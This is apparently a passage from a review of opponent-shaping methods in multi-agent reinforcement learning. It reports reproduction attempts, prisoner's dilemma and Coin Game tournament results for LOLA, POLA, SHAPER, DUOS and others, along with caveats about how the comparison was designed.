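Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the other methods and, with one exception, set the criteria for success in advance. LOLA met its criteria easily. With exact derivatives and the original payoffs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.04 and pairs of naive learners −1.98, compared with the published 2017 results of −1.06 and −1.98. The code for POLA's exact-value version also matched the original.

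LOQA and Advantage Alignment failed, so neither took part in the comparison. LOQA reproduced its published strategy for the prisoner's dilemma in one of three runs with the settings from Aghajohari and colleagues' paper, and in none of three with the settings from their released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs. Duque and colleagues had not released code for that experiment or published its payoffs, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the method and guess the payoffs. The failure may reflect a missing detail rather than a weak method, and it does not bear on Advantage Alignment's results in larger environments. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) chose the method for training language models because of those results and its modest computing needs.

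The results for several of the methods that did take part also need caveats. SHAPER fell slightly short of its pass mark in the prisoner's dilemma. COALA-PG finished last in that game, but Lee and colleagues had rebuilt it without released code. They also could not reproduce its training with a mixed group of partners, which its inventors had found necessary for cooperation. Reciprocator, from *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), passed with its released code but not with the formula in its paper.

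Lee and colleagues designed the tournament that their own method won. They published every pairing and flagged the doubtful entrants, which makes the results easier to check. A neutral organiser might still have chosen different games, lifetimes or versions of the methods.

### The Coin Game results leave out LOLA and POLA

The LOLA and POLA variants did not play the Coin Game, where they would have had to estimate derivatives from play. SHAPER won with 0.334 points per move, followed by M-FOS (0.194), DUOS (0.048), a naive PPO learner (−0.289) and Reciprocator (−0.559).

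DUOS learned no shaping in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for a separate change in each, so DUOS's rule could only multiply ordinary policy-gradient steps by a number between −1 and 1, which depended on the coins the players had last collected. After training, all these multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, which is almost exactly ordinary learning.

Other comparisons also leave gradient-based shaping out of this game. Lu and colleagues and the Reciprocator paper both excluded LOLA-DiCE and Meta-MAPG because of an experiment in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021). In that experiment, both agents received the sum of the two rewards, so there was no dilemma. PPO quickly learned to cooperate, but LOLA-DiCE still had not after 200 iterations. The paper attributes this to inefficient estimates of the opponent's gradients, which fits the theory about noise. The experiment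 is a weaker reason to exclude Meta-MAPG, which had no set of training opponents and so reduced to an ordinary policy gradient.

In the real Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues compared LOLA-DiCE with POLA-DiCE, and only POLA-DiCE cooperated. But POLA's behaviour varies between training runs, which a single average would hide. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) compared agents from six runs. Two exploited other POLA agents and could not cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four cooperated with their copies, but other POLA agents exploited them, as did an opponent that used tree search to look for the best reply.

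Comparisons with more than two players are rarer. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested LOLA and another shaping method in a donation game with ten agents, where its own method, COOPER, cooperated considerably more than either. COOPER evaluates other agents partly by gossip, and removing the gossip reduced cooperation. LOLA's update doesn't use reports from third parties, so the result may reflect the value of reputation in a group more than the quality of LOLA's gradients.
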